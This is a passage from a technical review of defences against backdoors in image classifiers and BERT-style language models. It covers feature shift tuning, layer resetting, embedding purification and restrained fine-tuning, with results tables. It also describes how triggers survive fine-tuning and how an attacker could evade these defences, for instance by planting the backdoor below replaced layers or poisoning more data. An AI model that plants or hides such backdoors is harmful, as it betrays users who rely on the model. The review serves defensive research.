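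The condition on the right keeps the new head *v* the same length as the old one, so the penalty equals *α*‖*v*<sub>old</sub>‖² times the cosine of the angle between the heads and depends only on the new head's direction. Without the condition, training could make the inner product arbitrarily negative by lengthening *v*, and the penalty would outweigh the task loss.

The procedure is short. The defender replaces the head with random weights, keeps all other layers as downloaded, and repeats three steps for each batch of clean images:

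1. Compute the gradients of the classification loss and update the lower layers in the usual way, *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇<sub>*θ*</sub>*L*.
2. Update the head with an extra push away from the old one, *v* ← *v* − *η*(∇<sub>*v*</sub>*L* + *αv*<sub>old</sub>).
3. Rescale *v* to the length of *v*<sub>old</sub>.

The penalty appears only in the head's update, but it affects the lower layers indirectly. Once the head has turned away from its old direction, the old features no longer give the right answers, so the loss can fall only if the features change too.

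Ideally, the defender would push the features of triggered images directly away from those of clean target images, but computing the features of triggered images requires the trigger. Min and colleagues use the old head as a stand-in. The attacker's training fitted that head to the features of both clean and triggered images, so its weights roughly indicate where the features of each class used to lie, including the target class and the triggered images grouped with it. The penalty applies to the weights for every class, so the defender does not need to know which class the attacker chose.

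This argument has a gap. The objective rewards moving the features, but the backdoor breaks only if triggered and clean features move differently. If training only shuffled the 512 features and shuffled the head's weights to match, the inner product would usually fall a great deal while every prediction, including those for triggered images, stayed the same. The formula doesn't rule this out, but it is unlikely because training uses only clean images. The model has to relearn how to classify those images under the new head, and nothing pushes it to preserve the trigger's effect. Experiments are needed to show whether that effect survives in practice.

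### What it achieved and what it cost

The researchers tested FST on CIFAR-10 against six attacks at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, plus one attack designed to evade defences. They ran FST for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, which is about 80 steps with batches of 128 images, and ran FE-tuning and FT-init for 100 epochs. On Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, they used Swin, a transformer rather than a convolutional network like ResNet, pretrained on a large image collection. The defence used 5% of the training data.

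The table gives the average ASR followed by the average clean accuracy, both in per cent. These averages are calculated from the individual results because a few of the averages printed in the paper are wrong. For FE-tuning on CIFAR-100, for example, the paper prints an average ASR of 32.56%, although no single result is above 0.71%.

| Data and network | No defence | FE-tuning | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
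| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8 / 94.1 | 11.8 / 91.5 | 43.9 / 93.4 | 0.5 / 93.1 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.2 / 97.4 | 43.9 / 95.2 | 67.0 / 97.3 | 0.4 / 96.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin | 95.4 / 85.2 | 0.0 / 71.5 | 1.9 / 80.4 | 0.2 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin | 87.4 / 85.4 | 0.3 / 72.3 | 0.4 / 80.3 | 0.3 / 80.0 |

On the two ResNet-18 datasets, FST removed the backdoors almost completely and lowered accuracy by about one point. Its worst result across the 19 CIFAR-10 models was an ASR of 3.07%. Other defences were much less consistent. ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons, averaged 7.9% on the same models, but most of that came from a single LC backdoor that it left at 98.2%. Defenders can't tell whether a defence will fail this way on their own model, so FST's consistency matters more than its average. FST also left an ASR of no more than 3.4% at high poisoning rates (10%, 20% and 30%), where ordinary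 fine-tuning had done well.

On the transformers, by contrast, FT-init was nearly as good as FST and kept slightly more accuracy, even though it needs no penalty and no old head. The researchers had also lowered *α* to 0.001, from 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so the two methods may have been nearly the same on Swin. All the methods lost a lot of clean accuracy, with FST losing about 5.5 points and FE-tuning more than 13. The defender had only about 25 clean images per class, which is little data for training a new head for 100 or 200 classes.

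FE-tuning and FT-init had another weakness on the traffic signs, where the ASR of the backdoors rose again as training went on. Min and colleagues interpreted this as the model gradually recovering its old features. FST kept the ASR low throughout. In 2024, members of the same group returned to the question of how easily a purified model relearns its backdoor.

They also varied the settings that a defender would have to choose without measuring the ASR. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets and Blended fell below 5% as *α* rose from 0 to 0.1. Beyond that point it stayed below 4%, while accuracy dropped by less than 1.5 points. Such a broad safe range is useful because a defender can pick a value well inside it. But the 200-fold difference between the values on CIFAR-10 and Swin suggests that the right range depends on the dataset and network. Cutting the clean data to 50 images, five per class,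 still left the overall ASR under 2%.

The design of the network mattered more. VGG19, an older convolutional network, has several linear layers in its head, and penalising only the last one failed to remove the backdoors. Summing the penalty over all the linear layers lowered the average ASR to 6.2%, but one backdoor still had an ASR of 45.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 87.2%. A defender who replaces only the last layer of a deeper head keeps other layers that the attacker trained.

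### Attackers who disguise the features

An attacker might try to defeat a defence that separates triggered features from clean ones by making the two harder to separate. Adaptive-Blend, an attack that other researchers had designed against defences that look for separate clusters, does this with two sets of images. On CIFAR-10, 150 images carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Another 150 carry the trigger but keep their true label, which teaches the network that the trigger alone does not determine the label. The features of triggered images then mix thoroughly with those of clean images.

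FST reduced this backdoor's ASR from 83.0% to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.4% to 0.7% on GTSRB. A variant that uses patches as triggers was slightly harder to remove. As the number of correctly labelled decoys rose from 150 to 450, the ASR after FST rose from 0.3% to 5.4%, but the ASR without any defence fell from 96.8% to 54.2%.

Min and colleagues also tested FST against an attacker who controls the whole training process and uses a second network to make triggered features indistinguishable from clean ones. They wrote their own version of the attack because they had no published code. FST left the success rate of all six of these backdoors below 1%, usually lowering accuracy by one or two points.

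These attackers were adapting to defences that search for separated features, but retraining can still overwrite a backdoor that evades such a search. None of them had prepared for a defender who replaces the classifier head and shifts the features away from the original one. An attacker who expected this would try to keep the backdoor working under any new head by placing it in the lower layers.

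### What is left of the case for high learning rates

Min and colleagues did not test super-fine-tuning. The highest learning rate they tried for a whole network was 0.03, less than a third of super-fine-tuning's usual peak, and an epoch on their 1,000 images has only about eight steps. The standard super-fine-tuning schedule had already failed against the Blended attack with five times as much data.

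So their failures at low poisoning rates are evidence against ordinary fine-tuning with little data, but they don't show whether a peak learning rate of 0.1 or 0.3 would remove a backdoor planted with 250 images. There is some reason to doubt it, since clean accuracy was already suffering at learning rates of 0.03 or below, and a much higher one would probably do more harm with so little fine-tuning data. The results do cast doubt on whether Sha and colleagues' findings extend to low poisoning rates, because all of their experiments used a rate of 10%, where the clean and backdoor features are more likely to be separate.

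The two groups' findings agree more than their methods suggest. Sha and colleagues had to replace the classifier's head when they moved it to a new task, so their conventional fine-tuning was effectively FT-init. It weakened BadNets and then stalled, much like FT-init at low poisoning rates. Sha and colleagues got past that point with a higher learning rate, while FST does so by making the old features useless, at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of super-fine-tuning's usual peak. A high learning rate is therefore only one way to move a model far from where it started.

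### Later re-runs

Other groups have since used FST as a standard defence when testing their own attacks, with mixed results. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) applied it to six existing attacks on four datasets, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, with clean data equal to 2% of the training set. After FST, 71 of the 72 backdoors had an ASR below 10%. The exception was WaveAttack at the 5% rate on CIFAR-10, where ASR ended at 13.8% and FST also cut clean accuracy from 89.1% to 74.1%.

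Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, got much worse results. They used the same network and dataset as Min and colleagues, poisoned 5% of the images and allowed the defender 500 clean ones. The ASR left by FST in each study, where the attacks overlap, was:

| Attack (5% poisoning, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Min and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Xu and Koffas |
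|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 |
| Blended | 3.1 | 2.1 | 100 |
| SSBA | 0.3 | 0.1 | not tested |
| WaNet | 0.3 | not tested | 0.0 |
| LC | 0.7 | not tested | 13.1 |

The result for Blended is hard to reconcile with the others. Having 500 clean images instead of 1,000 should not matter if 50 were enough in the original experiments. Small differences in how each group built the attack, or in which saved model they kept after tuning, may be responsible. The backdoor still worked every time, but the purified model's clean accuracy was 93.4%, about a point below where it started, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would have thought the purification had succeeded.

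The ranking of defences depends on which group tests them. Over the 12 existing attacks that Xu and Koffas tested, FST left an average ASR of about 31% and FT-SAM about 5%. In Min and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, FST left 0.5% and FT-SAM left 22%, but they used their own simplified version of FT-SAM because the original code was not yet public. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, since Min and colleagues had not tried some of the kinds among the 12, including one that edits the weights directly. Still, each method did best when run by its inventors or with its official code, which is a reason not to put much trust in either ranking.

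Chance may also affect the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times on one lightly poisoned CIFAR-100 model, clean accuracy hardly varied for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. They did not test FST. Min and colleagues report standard deviations across different attacks, which give little indication of how much the results would vary if a defender ran the same treatment twice on the same model.

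For transformers, the re-run by Wang and colleagues supports the original finding. On a larger Swin model and Tiny-ImageNet, FST left every existing attack with a success rate below 7% and lost an average of four points of clean accuracy. These backdoors may be easier to remove because of how researchers plant them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) points out that attackers of transformers commonly fine-tune a clean pretrained model on poisoned data, so the normal knowledge and the backdoor are "naturally decoupled from the start". Min and colleagues planted their Swin backdoors this way, with ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. That could explain why a new head was nearly enough on Swin but far from enough on ResNet-18, which had learned its features and its backdoor together from scratch. None of these studies tested the idea by training a transformer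 from scratch on poisoned data.

However, separation does not always help the defender. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that places triggered images where clean data are sparse, and it kept much of its effect after FST because training on clean images corrects little in such regions.

All these experiments started from backdoored models, and none of the FST results includes a matched clean control, so it is unknown how much accuracy a clean model would lose. Some loss is likely, because FST has to train a new random head on a small dataset even if the model has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that many defences reduced the accuracy of models without backdoors, and that researchers seldom report this loss.

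## Backdoors below the layers that get replaced

A new classifier head removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on the old head. Replacing the head alone often failed at low poisoning rates, so Min and colleagues also shifted the features. Language models add another difficulty because they keep separate weights for each word, and training on text that lacks a word may never change that word's weights.

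A text classifier built on BERT has an embedding table, a stack of layers and a head. The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each word or word fragment, and in the commonly used base version it has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then combine the rows for a given text into features that the head uses to classify the text.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in any of these stages. A backdoor in the head links certain features to the attacker's answer, and discarding the head removes it. A backdoor in the twelve layers produces abnormal features for texts that contain the trigger, and any new head will receive those features. A backdoor in the embedding table alters the trigger word's row. Many attacks change weights at more than one stage, so repairing one may not be enough.

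### Why a new head can inherit a backdoor

An attacker who publishes an encoder doesn't know which tasks its users will apply it to. A task-agnostic backdoor works anyway, because the attacker plants it in the encoder's features instead of tying it to a particular output. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) planted one in BERT. For each of ten tasks, they then added a new head and fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a user would.

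After fine-tuning on film reviews, the backdoored classifier was 92.4% accurate on ordinary text but 51.3% accurate on text containing the trigger, which is about chance for two classes. On a task with three classes, the trigger lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 33.0%. A clean BERT with the same fine-tuning scored 92.2% on the triggered reviews, so the trigger word alone did not cause the drop. On most tasks, the backdoor lowered performance on ordinary text by about 1% or less, so users had little reason to suspect it.

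This attacker can make the model fail but can't choose which wrong answer it gives. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied a more controlled attack that ties triggers to fixed features, much as BadEncoder does for images. If all texts containing a given trigger have nearly the same features *c*, each one's score for class *k* is about *v*<sub>*k*</sub> · *c* whatever else it says, where *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is the head's weights for that class.

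A new head has different weights, so it may assign the triggered texts to a different class, but they still share one class. Tuning on clean data doesn't correct this because clean texts have features in a different region.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) measured this effect in BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A text and its triggered version had a similarity of 0.97 in a clean BERT and 0.08 in a backdoored one. In the backdoored BERT, different triggered texts had a similarity of 0.99 to each other, compared with 0.69 for different clean texts.

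### Resetting more than the head

A defender can also reset some of the layers below the head to random weights before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried this on BERT by resetting the last layer, the pooling layer (which prepares the last layer's output for the head), or both. They then fine-tuned the whole model on clean data for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002. They tested the defence against NeuBA, the attack from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, and two versions of a similar attack called POR. The table gives the ASR in per cent on two film-review datasets (SST-2 and IMDB) and two datasets of offensive or abusive posts (OLID and Twitter).

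| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | OLID | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 8.0 | 9.3 | 30.9 | 7.4 |
| NeuBA, new head only | 75.9 | 11.2 | 87.9 | 26.9 |
| NeuBA, top layers also reset | 39.7 | 10.6 | 96.7 | 13.7 |
| POR-1, new head only | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 98.3 |
| POR-1, top layers also reset | 99.0 | 92.9 | 100 | 83.6 |
| POR-2, new head only | 99.6 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7 |
| POR-2, top layers also reset | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 100 |

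The reset changed clean accuracy by less than one point in all 12 cases, but it also did almost nothing against POR. NeuBA was weaker before the reset, which roughly halved its ASR on two datasets but raised it on OLID.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, also found that resetting the last layer, the pooling layer or both failed to remove their own task-agnostic backdoor. They suggest that the earlier layers connect the trigger to its features before the text reaches the top layers. New top layers transform those features differently, which may change the label each trigger produces, but the triggered texts remain distinct from other texts.

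If a backdoor sits below the layers that get replaced, resetting more layers should eventually remove it. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) tested this with a backdoored pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned to recognise cat and dog breeds. The researchers reset between zero and eight of the last convolutional layers before fine-tuning. The attack success rate stayed high until they reset the last four layers, but accuracy fell as they reset more. They concluded that no reset depth gave a model that was both safe and useful. The loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because people download a pretrained model to use what its layers have learned, and a small dataset can't replace that learning.

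Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, reaches deeper layers without resetting them completely. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues considered it promising against NeuBA, but Du and colleagues found it failed against their own attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests against POR-2, pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the ASR to 24.6% on IMDB but left it at 98.7% on OLID.

### Words that clean text never contains

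The embedding table is the hardest place for ordinary fine-tuning to reach. When a text passes through a classifier, the model looks up only the rows for the words in that text. Suppose the trigger is a rare word *t* with row *e*<sub>*t*</sub>. If *t* never occurs in the clean tuning data, changing *e*<sub>*t*</sub> slightly has no effect on the loss *L*, so the gradient is exactly zero and the update is

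*e*<sub>*t*</sub> ← *e*<sub>*t*</sub> − *η* · 0 = *e*<sub>*t*</sub>

The row stays the same for any learning rate *η* and any number of epochs, so Kurita and colleagues expected rare trigger words to survive fine-tuning.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is an exception. In its usual form it multiplies the row by 1 − *ηλ*, where *λ* is the decay strength. With *η* at 0.00002 and *λ* at a common value of 0.01, 11,000 steps (roughly three epochs on SST-2 in batches of 16) would shrink the row by about 0.2%. A learning rate 100 times higher would shrink it by only about 20%, and would probably ruin BERT. Further training on word prediction can also change the row, because many language models use the same table to score every word they might predict, including words absent from the text.

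*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that fine-tuning updates only the weights of neurons that at least one input activates, so a backdoor neuron that clean inputs don't activate barely changes. This is clearest with rare words, which a clean dataset may not contain.

A backdoor can fail even if fine-tuning leaves the trigger's embedding row unchanged, because the layers above must still turn that row into the attacker's answer, and fine-tuning changes those layers. A high learning rate might therefore break the backdoor there. But those layers never receive the row as input during tuning, so clean data don't directly train them to treat it differently.

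There is some evidence that stronger shrinkage helps. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence called RECIPE, which continues BERT's original pretraining on a small amount of unrelated text, with a penalty on large weights. Against POR-1, it cut the ASR from 100% to 24.8% on SST-2 and from 98.3% to 12.5% on Twitter, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point on each. On OLID the ASR was still 61.9%, twice the rate for a clean model. These results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the additional pretraining, or show whether the trigger words' embedding rows changed.

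### Repairing the embeddings directly

A defender who has a clean copy of the original model can reset suspicious rows without knowing the trigger. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who takes the official BERT, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and publishes the result. The defender can download the official weights but, in most experiments, has only 64 clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on those examples left the average ASR on three sentiment datasets at essentially 100%.

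Their method for the table, Embedding Purification, compares the two versions of each row. Common words normally move further than rare ones during fine-tuning, because they get more updates. A trigger word is rare in normal text but frequent in the poisoned data, so it moves much further than its normal frequency would predict. The defender computes a score for each word *i*:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = ‖*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ / log(max(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>, 20))

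Here *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the difference between the suspect row and the official one, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the word's frequency in a large body of ordinary text. In the paper's example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender restores the 200 highest-scoring rows to their official values.

The effect depended on where the attacker had put the backdoor. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues added the step to a defence that prunes and fine-tunes the model, which on its own had left all seven backdoors on SST-2 at 100% ASR. For the three attacks that directly edited the trigger word's embedding row, the added step cut the average ASR to about 11%. The other four, which planted a word or sentence trigger only through poisoned training examples, stayed at 100%. The layers above had presumably learned to respond to the trigger's normal embedding, so restoring it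 had no effect. The researchers' full defence also mixes the remaining weights with the official ones.

In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) address poisoned data instead, so the defender starts with a clean pretrained model. They noticed that trigger words stand out most when only the embedding table is trained. The rows for trigger words then moved almost 0.1 further than other rows, compared with 0.01 when they trained the whole model. Their defence trains the table on the suspect data in three rounds and flags the words whose rows move most. In those rows, it replaces the numbers that changed by more than the average with numbers from the padding token, a filler that makes texts the same length. A little fine-tuning on clean data then repairs the model.

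| Trigger (SST-2) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 6.0 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 5.5 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| Writing style | 54.7 | 6.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Sentence structure | 90.5 | 24.4 | 90.7 | 90.6 |

Sentence structure was the hardest trigger to remove, with an ASR of 37.4% after treatment on AG News, a set of news headlines. This trigger depends less on individual rows because it is a pattern in how words are arranged, although Jiang and colleagues found that it often involves words such as "when" and "if".

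They also tried replacing the flagged rows with those of the pretrained model, much as Embedding Purification does. This left the fixed-sentence trigger at 99.9%, while using padding rows brought it down to 4.9%. The sentence consisted of ordinary words, so restoring their normal embeddings let the model keep recognising it. Padding values remove much of the information the model gets from those words, which blocks the trigger even if the layers above would still respond to it.

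The method did much worse on a poisoned checkpoint. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to POR-1, the ASR was still 86.0% on SST-2 and 68.9% on Twitter. The method looks for rows that move quickly as the user trains on poisoned data. Here the user's data are clean and may not contain the trigger words, in which case those words' rows wouldn't move. The direct comparison in Embedding Purification doesn't depend on such movement, but it needs the official weights.

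### Why one image encoder recovered so quickly

In Sha and colleagues' experiment with BadEncoder, by contrast, fine-tuning every layer removed most of the backdoor in one epoch. That backdoor also worked through fixed features, so the type of backdoor alone doesn't explain the difference.

The learning rate may be part of the reason. Sha and colleagues used 0.0003, 15 times the 0.00002 that Zhao and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT. The type of input also differs. A rare word enters BERT through its own row of weights, which can go unused in clean text, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so every clean image helps to update the weights that process a trigger patch. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers in *Fine-mixing* also survived ordinary fine-tuning, although the defender there had only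 64 examples.

The results also don't divide neatly between image and language models. The ResNet-18 backdoor in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* survived resetting several layers and then fine-tuning on a new task. But in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), a language-model backdoor disappeared after 500 steps of ordinary training on clean web text, compared with about 400,000 steps for pretraining such a model. This happened no matter how long the attacker had trained the backdoor, and training on books or Wikipedia articles gave similar results.

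The tuning data may matter. Predicting the next word in varied text probably uses far more of a model than sorting film reviews into two classes, so it may change backdoor weights that the narrower task would leave alone. RECIPE's success is consistent with this, since it also continues pretraining. But the experiments also differ in their attacks, models and learning rates, so this explanation is still a guess. A direct test would use one backdoored encoder and vary only the tuning text, then only the learning rate.

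## Restrained fitting on poisoned data

In most of the experiments so far, the defender received a model that already contained a backdoor. Moderate fitting, the approach of Zhu and colleagues, is for a defender who has a clean pretrained language model and a poisoned dataset. The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are, and wants the model to learn the task but not the trigger.

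Backdoor Token Unlearning, by Jiang and colleagues, addresses the same threat by searching the embedding table for trigger words. In moderate fitting, the defender trains on the whole dataset, including the poisoned examples, without searching for triggers, and only limits how far the training goes.

### The argument for moderate fitting

The idea comes from research on mislabelled data. A pretrained language model tuned on data with some wrong labels first learns the patterns most examples share, then stops improving for a while, and finally memorises the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues expected a model to learn similarly from a poisoned dataset, since most of the examples teach the real task and only a few teach the trigger.

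Their argument depends on the model learning the main task before the trigger, and on the defender being able to hold training in the interval between the two.

Zhu and colleagues recorded clean accuracy and the ASR throughout training to check which rose first. They trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, on film reviews from SST-2, with four meaningless words as triggers. When the model had plenty of freedom to change, accuracy rose before the ASR, and both ended up high. At a point between the two rises, the features of negative reviews containing a trigger overlapped with those of ordinary negative reviews, so the model still classified the triggered reviews as negative. By the end of training, the triggered reviews had formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word. When the researchers tightly restricted how much the model could change, its final features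 looked like those of the unrestricted model at the earlier point.

The second premise is harder for a defender to use. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't see when the ASR starts to rise, so they have to guess when to stop. Stopping when accuracy levels off works only if the model finishes learning the task before it starts learning the trigger.

### Passing the adapter through a bottleneck

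The most elaborate of the three restrictions Zhu and colleagues propose is reducing the model's capacity, meaning how freely training can change it. They reason that a pretrained model can learn most language tasks by adjusting only a few dimensions.

They applied this to LoRA, Adapter and Prefix-Tuning, all of which freeze the pretrained weights and train a small addition. Adapter inserts small new layers between existing ones, and Prefix-Tuning adds trainable vectors that the model processes along with the text.

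The ordinary versions of these methods were not restrictive enough. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA and Adapter did not defend well under normal settings. Adapter and Prefix-Tuning do not limit the rank of the change. LoRA limits it separately for each matrix, but a model has many matrices that can change independently, so together they can still fit both the task and the trigger.

Their solution is to generate all the adapter's weights from one small source. Suppose the adapter has *N* trainable matrices, *W*₁ to *W*<sub>*N*</sub>. The procedure is:

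1. Flatten each matrix row by row into a vector, so that a matrix with *d*₁ rows and *d*₂ columns becomes a vector of *d*₁ × *d*₂ numbers.
2. Join these vectors end to end into one long vector, *V*<sub>all</sub>, with *d*<sub>all</sub> numbers.
3. Instead of training *V*<sub>all</sub> directly, compute it as

*V*<sub>all</sub> = Proj₂(*σ*(Proj₁(*E*)))

4. Cut *V*<sub>all</sub> back into the original matrices and use them in the model.

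Here *E* is a single trainable vector. The linear layer Proj₁ reduces *E* to *d*<sub>*I*</sub> numbers, where *d*<sub>*I*</sub> is the bottleneck size. The function *σ* applies a simple non-linear change to each number, and the linear layer Proj₂ expands the result to *d*<sub>all</sub> numbers. Training adjusts *E*, Proj₁ and Proj₂ while the pretrained weights stay frozen. Zhu and colleagues tried bottleneck sizes of 256, 32, 4, 2 and 1.

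For example, a rank-8 LoRA on two square matrices in each of RoBERTa's 12 layers has 294,912 trainable numbers. With a bottleneck of 1, all of them are multiples of a single number, and Proj₂ holds the multipliers.

However, the formula does not strictly limit which adapter weights training can reach. Proj₂ is itself trainable and has at least one weight for every number in *V*<sub>all</sub>, so even with a bottleneck of 1 it could produce any adapter. The restriction has to come from how training proceeds. Write *h* for the output of the bottleneck, *P* for the weights of Proj₂ and *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to *V*<sub>all</sub>. One step of plain gradient descent changes *P* by −*ηgh*ᵀ, and so, with *h* held fixed, it changes *V*<sub>all</sub> by

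−*η*‖*h*‖²*g*

where *η* is the learning rate. A narrower bottleneck has fewer numbers in *h*, so ‖*h*‖² is usually smaller and every step is shorter.

On this reading, a small bottleneck protects the model much as a low learning rate does. It would delay learning of the trigger rather than leave too little capacity to learn it, so the model could eventually learn the backdoor with longer training. The capacity experiments lasted 10 epochs, which is too short to rule this out.

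### Fewer epochs and smaller steps

Under the other two restrictions, the defender fine-tunes all the weights as usual but for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues compared 10, 2 and 1 epochs, then fixed the number of epochs at 10 and reduced the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0000005.

They expected shorter training and a lower learning rate to be roughly interchangeable, and their results for a sentence trigger largely agree. Two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000005 and ten epochs at 0.000001 have the same product of epochs and learning rate, and both gave a clean accuracy of 93.03%. The ASR was 86.95% with the shorter training and 94.08% with the lower rate. One epoch at 0.000005 and ten at 0.0000005 also have the same product. Their accuracies were similar, at 90.77% and 91.60%, but the ASR was 35.20% with the shorter training and 60.75% with the lower rate.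 Shorter training gave a lower ASR in both pairs, but two pairs with one trigger are too few to establish a general rule.

### Word triggers and the poisoning rate

Moderate fitting worked best against meaningless trigger words. With Adapter on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The ASR also dropped sharply with LoRA and Prefix-Tuning, and on two other datasets, AG News and a collection of hateful and offensive posts.

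ONION, a filter that removes words that don't fit their context, can do nearly as well against this kind of trigger. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it left an ASR of 10.20%, compared with 7.89% for moderate fitting. Moderate fitting had a much larger advantage against triggers that contain no odd words.

One of these is the syntactic trigger, for which the attacker paraphrases sentences into a particular grammatical structure. The researchers compared it with the word trigger at several poisoning rates, using LoRA with a bottleneck of 1 for 10 epochs:

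| Poisoning rate (SST-2) | ASR, word trigger (%) | ASR, syntactic trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.2 | not tested |
| 5% | 11.0 | not tested |
| 7.5% | 11.5 | not tested |
| 10% | 11.6 | 42.1 |
| 12.5% | 14.5 | 48.4 |
| 15% | not tested | 53.8 |
| 17.5% | not tested | 61.6 |
| 20% | not tested | 65.9 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 92.6% throughout, so a defender would have seen nothing wrong as the backdoor grew stronger. At the 10% rate, the syntactic trigger was far more successful than the word trigger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the syntactic trigger changing the whole sentence.

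When a clean model undergoes restrained training, fewer poisoned examples make it less likely to acquire the backdoor. An attacker can therefore weaken the defence by poisoning more of the data, at the risk that someone inspecting the dataset will notice. The poisoning rate had the opposite effect in Min and colleagues' purification experiments, where backdoors planted with few poisoned images were harder to remove.

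A low poisoning rate gives little protection without such restraint. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) trained image classifiers on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and found that four of six attacks reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Some of the stronger attacks succeeded with 50 or 100 poisoned images.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their explanation extends beyond backdoors. They mixed the 6,920 training reviews in their version of SST-2 with 464 examples from AG News, a news topic classification dataset. The news examples formed a small second task, with no triggers or false labels. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 92.20% on the reviews and from 95.42% to 71.21% on the news. Reducing the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0000005 had a similar effect, as accuracy fell from 94.23% to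 91.93% on the reviews and from 93.05% to 69.13% on the news.

This supports the claim that restraint mostly affects patterns that are rare in the training data. The model still learned a good deal of the rare task, since its accuracy was above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four topics. But the news examples were legitimate data, so the result also shows that restraint can reduce accuracy on useful examples. A defender whose dataset contains a small but important group of unusual examples could lose accuracy on that group without noticing it in the overall average.

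### Triggers that still get through

It was harder to keep the model from learning two other triggers on SST-2, a fixed sentence inserted into the review and a rewrite of the review in the style of the Bible. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent.

| Restriction | Setting | Sentence trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck (LoRA) | 32 | 94.6 / 100 | 94.7 / 86.0 |
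| | 4 | 94.0 / 98.4 | 94.0 / 61.5 |
| | 1 | 92.8 / 42.2 | 91.4 / 60.9 |
| Epochs | 10 | 94.9 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 86.2 |
| | 2 | 93.0 / 87.0 | 94.0 / 72.2 |
| | 1 | 90.8 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 61.8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 94.8 / 100 | 94.2 / 86.2 |
| | 0.000001 | 93.0 / 94.1 | 93.3 / 61.2 |
| | 0.0000005 | 91.6 / 60.8 | 91.8 / 42.2 |

The lowest ASR was 35.2% for the sentence trigger and 42.2% for the style trigger, and accuracy at those settings was two to four points below its best. A bottleneck of 4 stopped the word trigger with Adapter, but with LoRA it left the sentence trigger's ASR at 98.4%.

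Waiting for accuracy to level off was also a problem with the sentence trigger. After two epochs, the ASR was already 87.0%, but accuracy was still nearly two points below its level after ten. The model had learned most of the backdoor before it finished learning the task, so the defender had to stop early to limit the backdoor and accept a less accurate classifier.

For the style trigger, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 42% comes from the backdoor. Rewriting a review in biblical language can obscure its meaning, so a clean model would misread some of these reviews too. Testing a matched clean control on the same texts would separate these mistakes from the backdoor's effect.

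Zhu and colleagues compared moderate fitting with four other defences, and it had the lowest ASR against all four text triggers. However, their figures for moderate fitting came from different restrictions. Those for the sentence trigger match LoRA with a bottleneck of 1, while those for the style trigger match the lowest learning rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the best restriction for it. With LoRA and a bottleneck of 1 for every trigger, the ASR was 11.6% for words and 42.1% for syntax (both at the 10% poisoning rate), 42.2% for the sentence and 60.9% for style. These rates are still much lower than those of the other defences, except on the word trigger, where ONION's was slightly lower.

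Small differences between these figures may not mean much, because Zhu and colleagues did not report error bars, saying the effects were large enough not to need them.

Shorter training and lower learning rates had little effect on the syntactic trigger in AG News. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing changes these news texts so much that the trigger becomes easy to learn. They also tried both restrictions on images, using VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Training for five epochs at a low learning rate sharply reduced the ASR of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 but also lowered accuracy somewhat. The same restrictions did not stop a Blended trigger, which covers the whole image.

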